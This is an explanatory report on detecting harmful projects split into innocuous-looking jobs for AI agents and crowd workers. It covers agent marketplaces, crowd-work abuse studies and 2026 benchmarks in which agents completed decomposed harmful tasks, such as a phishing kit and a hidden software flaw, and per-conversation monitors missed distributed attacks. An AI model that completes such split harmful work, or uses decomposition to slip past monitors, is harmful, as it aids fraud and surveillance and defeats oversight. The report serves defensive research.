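# How to detect harmful projects split into small jobs for AI agents

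## Who sees what when a project is split into small jobs

AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work with tools, now take paid jobs from strangers. Some find jobs on online marketplaces, and others sell their services through a programming interface open to any program that pays. Most of the work is routine and legitimate, but this arrangement also lets a client divide a harmful project into jobs that each look harmless, and give them to workers who never see the whole project. This is usually called decomposition. Those in a position to catch it include marketplace staff, payment firms, the companies that supply AI models and anyone who runs an agent for hire.

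The problem predates AI agents. Jonathan Zittrain's *Work the new digital sweatshops* (2009) discusses Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks, such as labeling pictures, for as little as a penny each. Zittrain suggested that Iran's leaders could ask the site's workers to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of the country's 72 million citizens. He estimated that this would cost $17,000 per protester at the site's rates. He did not show his arithmetic, so the figure is only a rough sign that a government could afford it.

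A worker in this example gets some photographs and is asked whether they show the same person. Everything the worker is told is true, but the job leaves out who ordered it and what will happen to the person in the photographs, which are the facts that make it harmful. An AI agent given the same job would lack the same facts. The practical question is who besides the client can see enough of the project to notice the harm.

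### How an agent comes to work for a stranger

Most marketplaces follow roughly the same sequence. A client posts a job, and an agent or its owner (the person or firm that runs the agent and collects its pay) accepts it. Someone holds the client's money until the agent delivers the work, then releases it to the owner.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out this sequence in detail. It is a draft standard for running such jobs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The client creates a job with a written description and a deadline, and names an evaluator to judge the result. Client and worker agree on a price, and the client pays it into escrow, here a program on the blockchain that holds the money until the job ends. Once the worker submits something, only the evaluator can release the payment or reject the work. If the deadline passes without a decision, the client can reclaim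 the money. The client may also be the evaluator, so a job can be completed without any third party looking at it.

Each job's public record lists the blockchain addresses of the client, the worker and the evaluator, along with the job's description, budget, deadline and current status. The work is stored elsewhere, and the worker submits only a short reference to it, such as a hash, which is a fingerprint computed from a file. The description can also be just a pointer to a brief that the client keeps elsewhere. Somebody who reads the ledger afterwards can therefore learn which address paid which, when and how much, and perhaps what for, but not what the worker delivered. Crapis and colleagues list a know-your-customer check among the possible uses of optional add-on programs, but the client chooses the add-on.

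The crypto exchange OKX opened a marketplace of this general kind on 30 June 2026. Builders list their agents and prices, and agents post work for other agents, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). OKX announced escrow for complex work and instant payment per call for standard services. A day later, Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reported that escrow and dispute resolution were still "coming soon", and that the early business was in cheap repeated calls such as market data queries. Castro's account is probably closer to what worked at launch, since it covers what agents were buying.

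OKX (2026) also publishes an instruction file that agents load to use the job side of the marketplace. It sets up three roles: an agent that publishes the job and reviews the result, an agent that does the work, and evaluator agents that vote on disputes. The agents communicate over end-to-end encrypted channels, so the marketplace cannot scan the messages unless one of the agents passes on a copy. The working agent handles the whole exchange "without step-by-step user involvement", so its owner may read the brief only after the agent has finished, or never.

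Every agent on the OKX marketplace has a lasting identity that builds up a reputation, but this helps less than one might hope. The identities follow another Ethereum standard, ERC-8004. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that each identity under this standard is a transferable token, so a buyer would presumably take over its track record. Many identities also have no working agent behind them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two empirical studies of the ERC-8004 registries. One found many placeholders among the registrations, and the other found that most of the evidence of real activity came from a small subset.

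Direct calls skip most of these steps, with no posted job, bidding or evaluator. The most widely deployed payment protocol for them is x402. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A program asks a web service for something, and the service replies with its payment terms. The program signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and covers the network fee. The service receives the request and a wallet address, but may have no other information about the caller, because the blockchain doesn't record who controls a payment. Sellers can be just as anonymous. OKX's payment documentation promises that they can start charging without registering.

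AI agents also hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a site that exists for this purpose.

### How much paid work there is

Not much, as far as anyone can tell, and the headline numbers are badly misleading.

Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Base, one of the main blockchains for this traffic, over the 280 days ending on 23 June 2026. They traced where the paying wallets had got their money and where it went afterwards. In 21.2% of the payments, the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets, typically ones with the same funder. The other 15% reached someone outside the cluster. Of the $44.1 million, only $187,861 demonstrably went from outside customers to a service in the protocol's main public catalogue. Genuine independent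 trade lies between that sum and $20.3 million, and the blockchain data cannot narrow the range.

Anyone can easily inflate the payment count because facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $355,583 in fees. The number of offers in the catalogue also overstates the supply. The 25,163 offers on Base led to only 811 distinct payees, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

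Other counts use different data, and most are also low. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research Visa commissioned, counts $15.0 million in x402 payments between May 2025 and April 2026, spread over 109.6 million payments, after removing identified wash and test activity. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its own totals work out to about 14 cents, so a minority of larger payments probably makes up most of the value. The blockchain data firm Bitquery found that x402-type payments on five blockchains came to $2.6 billion in August 2026. Almost nine tenths of that money passed through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains. The agents on Base and Polygon made seven tenths of the payments but moved about $57,000.

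AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* gives a similar order of magnitude for more recent weeks, with 3.15 million calls in the 30 days to 2 December 2026, worth $74,931 at the sellers' list prices. AgentMarketIndex is a little-known tracker, and list price times calls is not revenue. Still, the two estimates use quite different methods, and both suggest tens of thousands of dollars a month.

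Sellers report a higher figure for jobs that one agent gives another. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, the proposal for ERC-8183 cited more than $3 million in transactions between agents on Virtuals, an early agent marketplace. *SoK* warns that nobody has audited this number. ASPERN's *Where agents are being paid*, another small tracker, counts 411,027 jobs between agents on Base and a total of $1.0 million settled between agents. The two totals may not cover the same transactions, but the threefold gap is a good reason to check the larger one before repeating it.

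Single workers fare even worse. Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* retells how an operator signed an agent up to seven job boards on the first night of September. On one of them, TaskMarket, the agent completed 192 tasks and won the award for every one. By morning, the operator had no spendable money from any of the boards. TaskMarket's homepage showed 32,000 agents online and about $2,400 settled since launch. Another agent, on a board that pays through the card processor Stripe, earned $14.99 from seven contracts and then lost $12.60 of it in disputes. These are second-hand anecdotes, but they fit the ledger data.

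The small totals are not reassuring, because blockchain counts miss payments made by card or through Stripe, and nobody has published a comparable count of those. Money is also a poor measure of harm here, since the jobs in Zittrain's example cost pennies. The figures do rule out any claim that millions of agents already earn substantial income from strangers, but they don't support a confident estimate of how many harmful projects pass through these markets.

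### What each party sees

Six parties handle some part of a job. The table describes the ordinary situation, and particular marketplaces will depart from it.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The whole project, every job and every result | How the worker got the result, and whether the worker passed parts of it to others |
| Agent | The brief, the files, the messages and its own work on this job | The client's real identity and purpose; other jobs, unless the owner has given the agent a memory |
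| Owner | The agent's logs and earnings across every job it has taken | Jobs that went to other owners' agents |
| Platform | Accounts, job descriptions, prices and times, and which worker took which job | Encrypted messages, work that the parties exchange elsewhere, and the client's jobs on other platforms |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and time, plus identity details if it collects them | What the job was; for a bare wallet, who controls it |
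| Model provider | Everything the agent sends to the model and everything the model returns, under the owner's account | The client's account and payments; all of it, if the owner runs a downloadable model on private machines |

The model provider, the company whose AI model the agent runs on, can see more of the work's content than the platform can, including photographs. But its customer is the agent's owner, and it sees the client only through text that the agent passes along. The platform has good records of who posted what but may not see the work itself. A payment firm that handled every one of Zittrain's jobs would see a long run of tiny payments from one payer, and an ordinary photo-labelling project would produce the same pattern.

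Owners may see more than their row suggests. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* simulates a gig economy in which a small number of AI agents won most of the work, because an owner can copy an agent cheaply and run it on many jobs at once. Work was far more concentrated than it is among human workers. If real markets become similarly concentrated, several parts of a split project could easily end up with one owner. That would help detection only if the owner kept the logs and somebody read them, and owners currently have little reason to do so. Visa notes that when an agent's purchase goes wrong, it isn't obvious who is responsible, and the candidates it lists are the person who delegated the task, the platform, the model's developer and the merchant. It is similarly unclear who is responsible for an agent's paid work.

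### Four ways to spread the jobs

Who could notice a split project depends heavily on how the client spreads the jobs.

If the client gives every job to one agent in a single conversation, both the agent and the model provider can see all the earlier requests when a new one arrives. In Zittrain's example, the agent would see repeated comparisons against the same set of demonstrators. It would have enough information to work out what the project was for, though it might still fail to do so.

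The client may instead keep one account and start a separate conversation for each job. An agent usually begins a conversation with no memory of the last one, so it again sees only a few photographs and a question. The account name still links the jobs in the platform's records, and in the owner's logs if the same owner's agents did the work. To use that link, the platform or owner needs a stateful monitor. A monitor is software, often itself a language model, that reads requests and flags suspected misuse. A stateful one keeps a record of earlier requests and judges them together with the new one.

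When the client uses several accounts, the jobs no longer share a name, so somebody must find linkage, meaning evidence that the accounts belong to the same client. Accounts cost very little where they are only wallets. Ling and colleagues traced one cluster of 337 wallets to a single funder that had sent them identical sums of $50 or $40. They also explain that a shared funder is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that hold wallets for their customers routinely top up many unrelated agents from one treasury.

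If the client spreads the jobs over several platforms, no marketplace has a record of all of them. A payment firm that serves several of the platforms might have records of all the payments, but it wouldn't know what the jobs involved. A model provider might see the content of every job without knowing who the client is. Catching such a project will generally take two or more companies that are willing to share information.

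These distinctions depend on who is looking. Suppose a client posts ten jobs from one marketplace account, and agents with ten different owners take them. The marketplace sees one client with ten jobs. The model provider sees ten customers who have no connection to one another, so it cannot uncover the project by linking their accounts. The provider can also make the opposite mistake, because a busy agent may work for hundreds of strangers whose requests all arrive under its owner's account. A stateful monitor that pooled everything in that account could mistake jobs from unrelated clients for parts of one harmful project.

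### Why honest clients divide their work too

It would be convenient if division were itself a warning sign. It isn't, because dividing work is the whole point of these markets.

Projects are sometimes split because their parts require different skills. Zittrain described a pyramid of online labour, with prizes of up to $20,000 at the top for problems that companies could not solve in-house, and picture labelling for pennies at the bottom. A firm with one large project may need both kinds of work, and has no reason to buy them from the same worker. Projects are also split for speed. When Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed a Red Cross hotline in 2005, LiveOps, a company that directs home-based phone workers over the internet, had 300 people answering calls within three hours. Each did a small part of the work, and a few days later they had handled more than 17,000 calls.

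Clients also save money by splitting a project into pieces that cheap agents can handle. Small standard jobs attract many bidders, and in the simulation in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, as soon as agents could see rival bids, they undercut one another and wages fell sharply.

Confidentiality also leads honest clients to tell each worker as little as possible, as harmful clients do, which makes the harmful ones harder for a defender to spot. A company with an unannounced product doesn't want any one contractor to work out the whole plan, and a hospital should not show a contractor more of a patient's file than the job requires. Zittrain noted that many of the services of 2009 asked workers not to disclose even that they had worked for a given firm. So it is normal for a brief to omit the client's name and the purpose of the work.

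Workers may also split jobs themselves. *EpochX* (2026) presents a marketplace design in which any person or agent who takes a job can split it and repost the parts for others to claim. Those who claim the parts then deal with the reposter as their client and are one step further removed from the person who originally wanted the work. This can happen even when no one intends to hide anything.

Splitting a project into small jobs is evidence that a client is harmful only to the extent that harmful clients do it more often than honest ones. On a marketplace built for small jobs, nearly every client does it, so it is very weak evidence. The content of a job may not distinguish harmful clients from honest ones either. After a hurricane, a relief organisation trying to reunite families could post the same job as in Zittrain's example, asking whether photographs show the same person, and it would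 have good privacy reasons to leave out the names.

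## What freelance and crowd-work platforms have already seen

People have sold small jobs to strangers online since at least 2004, and clients have used some of that work to do harm. Researchers have counted abusive jobs and recorded what they paid, and a few have run experiments to test whether workers refuse them. Most of the abuse they counted was easy to recognise because the job descriptions asked for it outright, but many workers still took the jobs. Cases like Zittrain's, where the description doesn't reveal the harmful purpose, are much harder to count. The known ones were exposed mainly by leaks and journalists.

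### Jobs that asked for abuse outright

The largest early count covers Freelancer.com, where clients post jobs and workers bid for them. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues collected 842,199 jobs from February 2004 to April 2011. They read a random sample of 2,000 and judged 29.2% abusive. The abusive jobs included creating web accounts in bulk, supplying fake followers, posting spam, and writing articles or planting links to raise a site's search ranking.

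The 29% is a reasonable estimate of how much work broke somebody's rules, but a poor measure of serious harm. "Abusive" here mostly means breaking the rules of some web service, and about a third of the abusive jobs were for articles aimed at search engines, which are more a nuisance than a danger. The count also misses some abusive jobs. Private jobs, which clients offer to one particular worker, made up 6.9% of the sample, and Motoyama and colleagues counted them as legitimate because they usually couldn't read the details.

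The work was cheap. A thousand phone-verified Gmail accounts cost about $300, a thousand Facebook friends cost $26, and clients typically offered $2 to $4 for an article. The targeted sites could push prices up. After the classified-ads site Craigslist began requiring phone verification, verified accounts there cost ten to twenty times as much as verified Gmail accounts.

Few of these purchases were worth much alone. An account, for example, becomes useful when the client sends spam or posts advertisements from it, and Motoyama and colleagues describe each kind of job as a building block in a larger advertising business. This was decomposition in a loose sense, though clients seem to have divided the work to save money, and they made little effort to hide what they wanted.

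As a test, the researchers hired ten workers to each bring about a thousand followers to a separate page on a social network. Some pairs of workers had up to half of their followers in common, so they were probably using a common pool of accounts or passing the job to the same subcontractors. One seller of email accounts charged $20 per hundred on a retail site and hired people on Freelancer to create similar accounts for $10 to $20 per thousand. The account that accepts a job may therefore not belong to the person who does it.

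Ratings were no help. A worker rated 9.6 out of 10 filled an order for 5,000 email accounts by repeatedly pasting in the same 508. Past activity was little better, because few people specialised in abuse. Workers who bid on at least one abusive job made 70–80% of their other bids on ordinary work. The clients had similarly mixed records, with 60–70% of their jobs outside the abusive categories, so a platform that cleared clients because most of their jobs looked fine would have cleared most of these.

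Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied "crowdturfing", their term in *Serf and Turf* for paying a crowd to imitate spontaneous public enthusiasm. In September 2011 they downloaded the records of two Chinese sites. Zhubajie, the country's largest crowd-work site, had a section for this work alongside its ordinary design and programming jobs, while Sandaha offered only crowdturfing. Together the sites had hosted about 79,000 campaigns, each an order for many copies of one small job, and 18.5 million individual jobs. The usual pay was 11 cents for each accepted piece of work, and close to 70% of the workers had earned less than a dollar in total. The paper puts total spending above $4 million, but its totals for the two sites add up to about $3.2 million.

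Wang and colleagues ran nine small advertising campaigns for real shops and got 894 submissions from 224 workers. On the microblog Weibo and on discussion forums, more than 80% of the submissions arrived within an hour, so a moderator who reviewed new campaigns once a day would have been too late to stop most of them.

Wang and colleagues also used keywords to sort campaigns on American sites. In October 2011, 12% of campaigns on Mechanical Turk were crowdturfing, against 70–95% on four smaller sites. An earlier study had found that 41% of work on Mechanical Turk was spam-related in 2010. Amazon enforced rules against such jobs and the smaller sites did not, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the work had moved to those sites. That is plausible, but they did not follow any client from one site to another, and the 41% came from a study by other researchers. The figures are decent evidence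 that a strict platform can clean up its own market, but they don't show whether the total amount of abuse fell.

The smaller sites had not changed much nine years later. *Bad Job*, by Yeung, Salsburg and Calandrino of the US Federal Trade Commission, followed three of them for 30 days in early 2020 and found 2,609 campaigns. More than half tried to influence search results, about half tried to inflate something on social media, and many did both. A single client had posted over 40% of the campaigns on Microworkers, the biggest of the three sites, and many of these differed only in the search term. A worker shown one of them would see a request to search for something and click on a result. The manipulation was much easier to recognize from the client's whole list.

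Yeung and colleagues warn that workers may be unable to recognise a bad campaign from its description. Workers also have a reason to keep quiet, because they may lose their pay if they report a problem halfway through a job. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) lists paid likes, comments and subscriptions among the jobs that Egyptian workers still do.

### Workers who could see the harm

Job counts show what clients asked for, but not how many workers read a posting and did not take the job. Walter Lasecki, Jaime Teevan and Ece Kamar tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems* (2014). They posted jobs in pairs, with the two jobs in each pair under different client names. The first job sent the worker to the second, which asked for the text in a picture. In some versions, the worker then had to return to the first job and report what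 the picture contained. Each job paid five cents, and 1,140 people took part, with at least 140 in every version.

When the first job only asked workers to do the second job and click "done", 73.8% finished. When it asked them to copy out the details of an obviously fake credit card, 62.1% finished, which was not a statistically significant drop. Even the fake card put some people off, since 78% came back in a comparison version that used handwriting instead of a card. With a photograph of a card that looked real, 32.8% still copied out what appeared to be a stranger's card number, so visible harm cut participation roughly in half.

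In a second experiment, the first job told workers what answer to give in the other. When the picture was hard to read and the suggested word was plausible, 75.0% finished, about the same as the baseline, and the suggested word became the most common answer. When the suggestion was plainly wrong, significantly fewer finished. Only 28% of those who answered typed the wrong word, and the rest ignored the instruction and transcribed the picture correctly. Workers can therefore spoil a bad job by accepting it and answering honestly, as well as by refusing it.

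Lasecki and colleagues did not find out why people dropped out. Some may have objected on principle, and others may have feared losing their accounts or suspected a trick. About a quarter of the workers did not finish even the baseline version, so not every missing answer was a refusal.

Pay explains at least part of workers' behavior. A follow-up study, *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015), again found that about a third of workers would pass on potentially sensitive information. Raising the pay doubled that share to about two thirds, close to the 62.1% who had copied the fake card in the earlier study, so higher pay may have cancelled most of the deterrent effect of visible harm. This comparison is rough because higher pay would probably have increased participation in the harmless versions too.

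People also accept risks to themselves for very little money. Schneier's *Paying People to Infect their Computers* quotes an experiment in which Nicolas Christin and colleagues paid home users to download and run an unknown program. The users could not know it was harmless. The researchers raised the payment each week, but even at one cent, 22% of the people who viewed the task ran the program.

### Workers who could not see it

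In the best-documented cases where a job's purpose was hidden from workers, the final customer was usually a government or its contractor. Much of the work was legal, and people disagree about whether it was harmful. The cases are still good evidence of how little workers can learn about a job's purpose from the job itself.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets. Google was building software for it, and in October 2017 sent images to the crowd-work company CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight. Crowd workers marked the objects in the images so that the software could learn to tell buildings from trees. The Intercept (2019) uncovered the arrangement from leaked emails, and a Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The executive said that clients could choose to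 show their names, but "most of the time, it's kept anonymous". A former worker said that a job usually came with some reason, such as helping machines recognise a product, but not the name of the company that would get the data.

When Google's own employees learned about the project, several resigned, others protested openly, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The Figure Eight executive knew of no similar discontent among the labellers, but an executive might not have heard about it. The labellers were also scattered contractors with little power to object even after the news broke, so ignorance was probably not the only reason for their silence.

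Premise Data ran a phone app that paid people for small errands, such as photographing places. By 2019 it had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries, according to PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. About half of Premise's clients were private businesses with ordinary questions about shops and competitors. The company also sold reconnaissance and opinion research to the US military and foreign governments. Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* quotes the Journal's account of a company presentation, which said that tasks should be designed to "safeguard true intent". Another document offered errands like counting bus stops, which would keep contributors moving while the app gathered background data. In such a job, the client is paying for the background data rather than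 the worker's answer, so a check on the question and the answer would find nothing wrong.

Contributors bore the risk. In 2019 one of them went to photograph a field in Ukraine and found a military checkpoint beside it. Armed soldiers chased the contributor away, and Premise says it deleted the task immediately, according to Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*, which quotes the Journal. The photographs were for a research project with US Defense Department funding. Accusers later claimed that Premise's gig workers in Ukraine were Russian agents helping to target military strikes. The chief executive responded that contributors gathered only publicly accessible data and that the company disclosed that it might sell the data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

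An insider may have raised the alarm well before the press did. Poulson writes in a newsletter that Premise sued a former employee in April 2019. The company alleged that this person had told the Gates Foundation, another of its clients, about the covert military work. The Journal's investigation came two years later and drew on federal spending records, other documents and interviews with former employees, Gizmodo reported.

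One case comes close to Zittrain's example. Workers in East Africa and South Asia uploaded photographs, labelled images and drew boxes around people in security-camera footage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2024 that their work went into facial recognition systems that helped to suppress dissent in Russia. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South* describes the workers as unwitting, and another of the network's articles names the platform as Toloka. The workers were training the system rather than picking out individual protesters, so each job was one step further from the harm than in Zittrain's example.

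The Bureau of Investigative Journalism returned to the subject in *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), which covers Appen, a large company that hires people worldwide for data work and has held $17 million in US military contracts. The title presents the workers' involvement as fact, but the summary says only that Appen's workers may have contributed to the military work without knowing it. The workers can't easily confirm or deny this themselves because they get so little explanation.

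Only one of these cases involves a worker who noticed something from the jobs alone. Kauffman (2026), in *Done Data Work?*, recalls labelling aerial and satellite images on Mechanical Turk for a client called GeoHIVE. The early jobs, from late 2016, were about whales, nesting cranes and Galapagos tortoises. Several years later, the client changed the instructions and asked for border crossings, with examples of footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert. Kauffman did a few and stopped. Kauffman and other workers looked into the client and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the US Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense.

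Kauffman never learned what the border images were for, and acknowledges that the project may have been a good one. Kauffman could become suspicious because the client had kept the same name for years and the earlier jobs were memorable enough for the change to stand out. Other workers helped to trace the owner. A Figure Eight worker with an anonymous client would have had much less information.

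### When agents do the hiring

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* covers all 303 jobs visible on 20 February 2026 on RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people. The earliest job was about two weeks old. Clients had posted 99 of the jobs through programming interfaces and the rest through the website. The site labelled the poster as "human" in 300 cases, including all 99 jobs posted through programming interfaces, so workers could not rely on the label to tell whether a person or an agent was hiring them.

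A person can also post through a programming interface, so those 99 jobs may not all have come from agents acting alone. Some of the accounts look automated. One posted 20 jobs under three different display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between jobs. An agent may also have posted through an ordinary browser session, which the researchers would have counted as a website job.

The researchers labelled the jobs independently and sorted the ones they considered abusive into six classes.

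| Class of abuse | Jobs | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonating someone at work or in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Getting past login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

The classes add up to 35 jobs, with two jobs appearing in two classes. But when the researchers tested simple screening rules on the same data, they counted 51 abusive jobs, and they don't explain the difference. Depending on which count is right, the abusive share is between 11% and 17%. The study's headline price of $25 is the median for all the jobs except two jokes, and most kinds of abuse cost less.

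A bigger difficulty is that the researchers had to infer purpose from the text. Reconnaissance is the largest class, and seven of its twelve jobs came from an automated system that asked people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and confirm its opening hours. Another job asked for photographs of a glacier with the location attached. These requests could be groundwork for something harmful, or they could be innocent. The researchers acknowledge that a request to check opening hours looks harmless whatever project it serves. The abuse count therefore depends partly on how suspicious the two researchers were.

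Openly dubious jobs still attracted applicants. The median job drew 29 applications, while one that asked for new email accounts drew 87 and the one about login codes drew 79. Application counts don't show how much work was done, though, and clients filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. More than half of the jobs dated from the site's launch week, when many people were probably just trying it out. The study covers what clients asked for at one time on a new site, and it doesn't measure how much harm followed.

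### What carries over to AI workers

The findings about clients should largely hold whether people or agents do the work. Abusive clients on Freelancer also posted ordinary jobs, and they would have the same reasons to do so on a marketplace for agents. A platform that compared a client's postings would still notice near-identical campaigns like those on Microworkers. Strict platforms would presumably still lose bad clients to lax ones, and moving would, if anything, be easier for a client that needs only a wallet to open an account.

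Like a crowd worker, an AI agent doing one small job can't see what the whole project is for. But where the platform shows the client's name, an agent with web access could look it up in seconds. Such an agent might well have found GeoHIVE's owner on the first job if its instructions had told it to check.

The refusal rates do not carry over to AI agents. The 32.8% in the credit card experiment comes from people on one site who were paid five cents, in or before 2014. Whether an agent refuses depends on how its model provider trained it and on its owner's instructions. Higher pay doesn't tempt an agent the way it tempted Lasecki's workers, but it can tempt the owner, who picks the model and writes the instructions.

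A client who hires a hundred people also has a hundred people judging the work separately, and sooner or later one of them may object or talk to a reporter. A hundred copies of one model with the same brief will probably make much the same decision. They may all refuse if the model recognises the problem, but if it doesn't, hiring more copies adds little chance that any of them will.

Defenders also can't count on projects being exposed the way the human cases were. Google employees protested, a former Premise employee allegedly warned another client, and Mechanical Turk workers compared notes. Agents don't normally do any of this, and one that starts each job with no memory of earlier jobs could label whales on Monday and border crossings on Tuesday without noticing the change. Its logs could partly make up for this. The Intercept needed leaked emails to reconstruct what the Maven labellers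 had worked on, whereas an agent's owner can keep every brief and answer.

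## What tests and incidents show about AI systems given split tasks

Crowd workers' refusal rates are a poor guide to how AI agents behave, but researchers have also tested agents directly. In three 2026 tests, agents completed far more harmful work when it was split into pieces than when it came as a single request. AI companies' reports on real misuse are consistent with these results, though they contain fewer numbers.

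In 2023, before there were paid agents, David Glukhov and co-authors described how somebody who can't get an AI model to answer a forbidden question may be able to ask many harmless ones whose answers together give the same information. They developed the idea in a 2024 paper. In work published in 2025, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself. Those studies covered models that produce text or images, while the 2026 tests use agents that can also operate software.

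### How much splitting helps

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) gave agents two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace, most often involving financial crime or tampering with records. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) spread a security flaw across ordinary software tickets, the short work orders that programmers receive. All three studies compared split work with a single request, but they counted success differently.

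| Test | What counts as success | Success with one request | Success with split work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | At least half the points on a checklist | 18.7% | 37.4% |
| DecompBench | Every check on the finished task passes | At most 2.8% for six agents, 15.7% for a seventh | 42.7–68.3% for the six, 32.0% for the seventh |
| MOSAIC-Bench | A real attack works on the finished software | 0–20.4% (four agents) | 53.3–85.9% (nine agents) |

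Isak and Dressman ran the cleanest comparison, because their agents got the same pieces every time. The success rate was 18.7% when all the pieces came in a single prompt, 26% when they came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new agent that had seen none of the earlier conversations. The researchers ran nine models 20 times on each project in each version, for a total of 1,080 runs. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures when the pieces went to separate agents, so the models' safeguards seem to account for at least part of the difference.

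Half the points were enough to count as a success, so a "success" may be a half-finished project. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that this threshold is a convention and that a different one would change the percentages.

The average also hides large differences between models. Splitting made no meaningful difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, but that doesn't make them safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest average score on the phishing project. GPT-5.6 Sol looks much better, because its published scores are too low for any of its runs to have reached the halfway mark. Yet it was one of the six models in DecompBench that completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks. One good test result therefore doesn't prove that a model resists split projects.

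DecompBench sets a stricter standard for success. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 task templates by hand and expanded them into the 253 tasks. An older model, GPT-4o, then split each task into parts, six on average. Three safety filters that checked each part separately classified about 97% of the parts as harmless. The researchers gave the agents the parts in order and cleared the conversation after each one.

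Six of the seven agents refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When the tasks were split, those six refused 5.5–16.6%, even though the researchers counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks and almost none of the split ones.

When agents failed to finish a split task, it was usually because of incompetence. Safety refusals explained at most about a third of these failures, and for some agents only a few percent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their developers' smaller models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking. Such errors are an unreliable defense because developers are trying hard to remove them.

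Kothamasu and colleagues also tested a small Llama model with its safety training removed. It completed none of the 253 tasks, though it never refused one, which suggests why a harmful client might want to hire a more capable agent despite its safeguards. But they tested the model only on whole tasks, so a weak model might still be able to complete some of the parts.

For MOSAIC-Bench, Steinberg and Gal wrote 199 series of three tickets and gave coding agents each ticket in a fresh session. The nine agents refused twice in about 1,790 attempts. An automatic test then attacked the finished software to check for the intended flaw. The researchers repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

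The researchers also gave four of the agents the whole change as one request. The two Claude agents, made by Anthropic, mostly refused. The two Codex agents, made by OpenAI, mostly did the work but wrote the code safely. Splitting the work largely defeated both protections. Five outside reviewers with coding experience read the tickets for 21 of the least conspicuous series and judged them unsuspicious at least 80% of the time, so people might not have done much better than the agents.

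### Seeing the whole project is not enough

The agents' lack of memory seems to explain only part of why split attacks succeed. When Steinberg and Gal let the agents remember all three tickets, the attack success rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, the most vulnerable agent, but by only 2 points for GPT-5.4, and it barely changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents. For the four agents with both measurements, memory closed between 4% and 35% of the gap between split work and a single request, which doesn't support the paper's summary that it closed about half.

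An agent can see every piece of a harmful project and still not notice that the project is harmful. One likely reason is that it was told to finish the ticket and wasn't asked to look for a harmful pattern. Steinberg and Gal's results for AI code reviewers fit this explanation. Reviewers that saw the combined code change and were told to review it normally approved about a quarter of the changes with a confirmed flaw. Five reviewers told to think like an attacker approved between 3.0% and 17.6% of them.

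Even a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) caught 88.4% of the flawed changes with these instructions. It also flagged 4.6% of 608 real code changes from GitHub, and Steinberg and Gal counted those flags as false alarms. These results are encouraging, but nobody in the experiment tried to write tickets that would get past the stricter reviewers.

Detection is harder still when an attacker splits the work across several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a monitor reading one conversation at a time caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

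### What the tests leave out

The single requests in these tests differed in how clearly they showed the harm. In DecompBench, the whole task stated the harmful goal but the parts did not, so the comparison measures the combined effect of dividing the work and leaving out its purpose. Isak and Dressman's single prompt contained the same pieces as their split version, which is probably one reason they found a doubling while Kothamasu and colleagues found at least a fifteenfold increase for six of their agents.

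MOSAIC-Bench may have a similar problem. Steinberg and Gal describe their single request as an ordinary engineering ticket that did not ask for a security flaw. But in some of the refusals they quote, the agent objects that the request explicitly asked for one. A harmful client on a marketplace would be unlikely to reveal the purpose whether or not they split the job, so the smaller effect in *Magnet* is probably a better estimate of how much splitting would help such a client.

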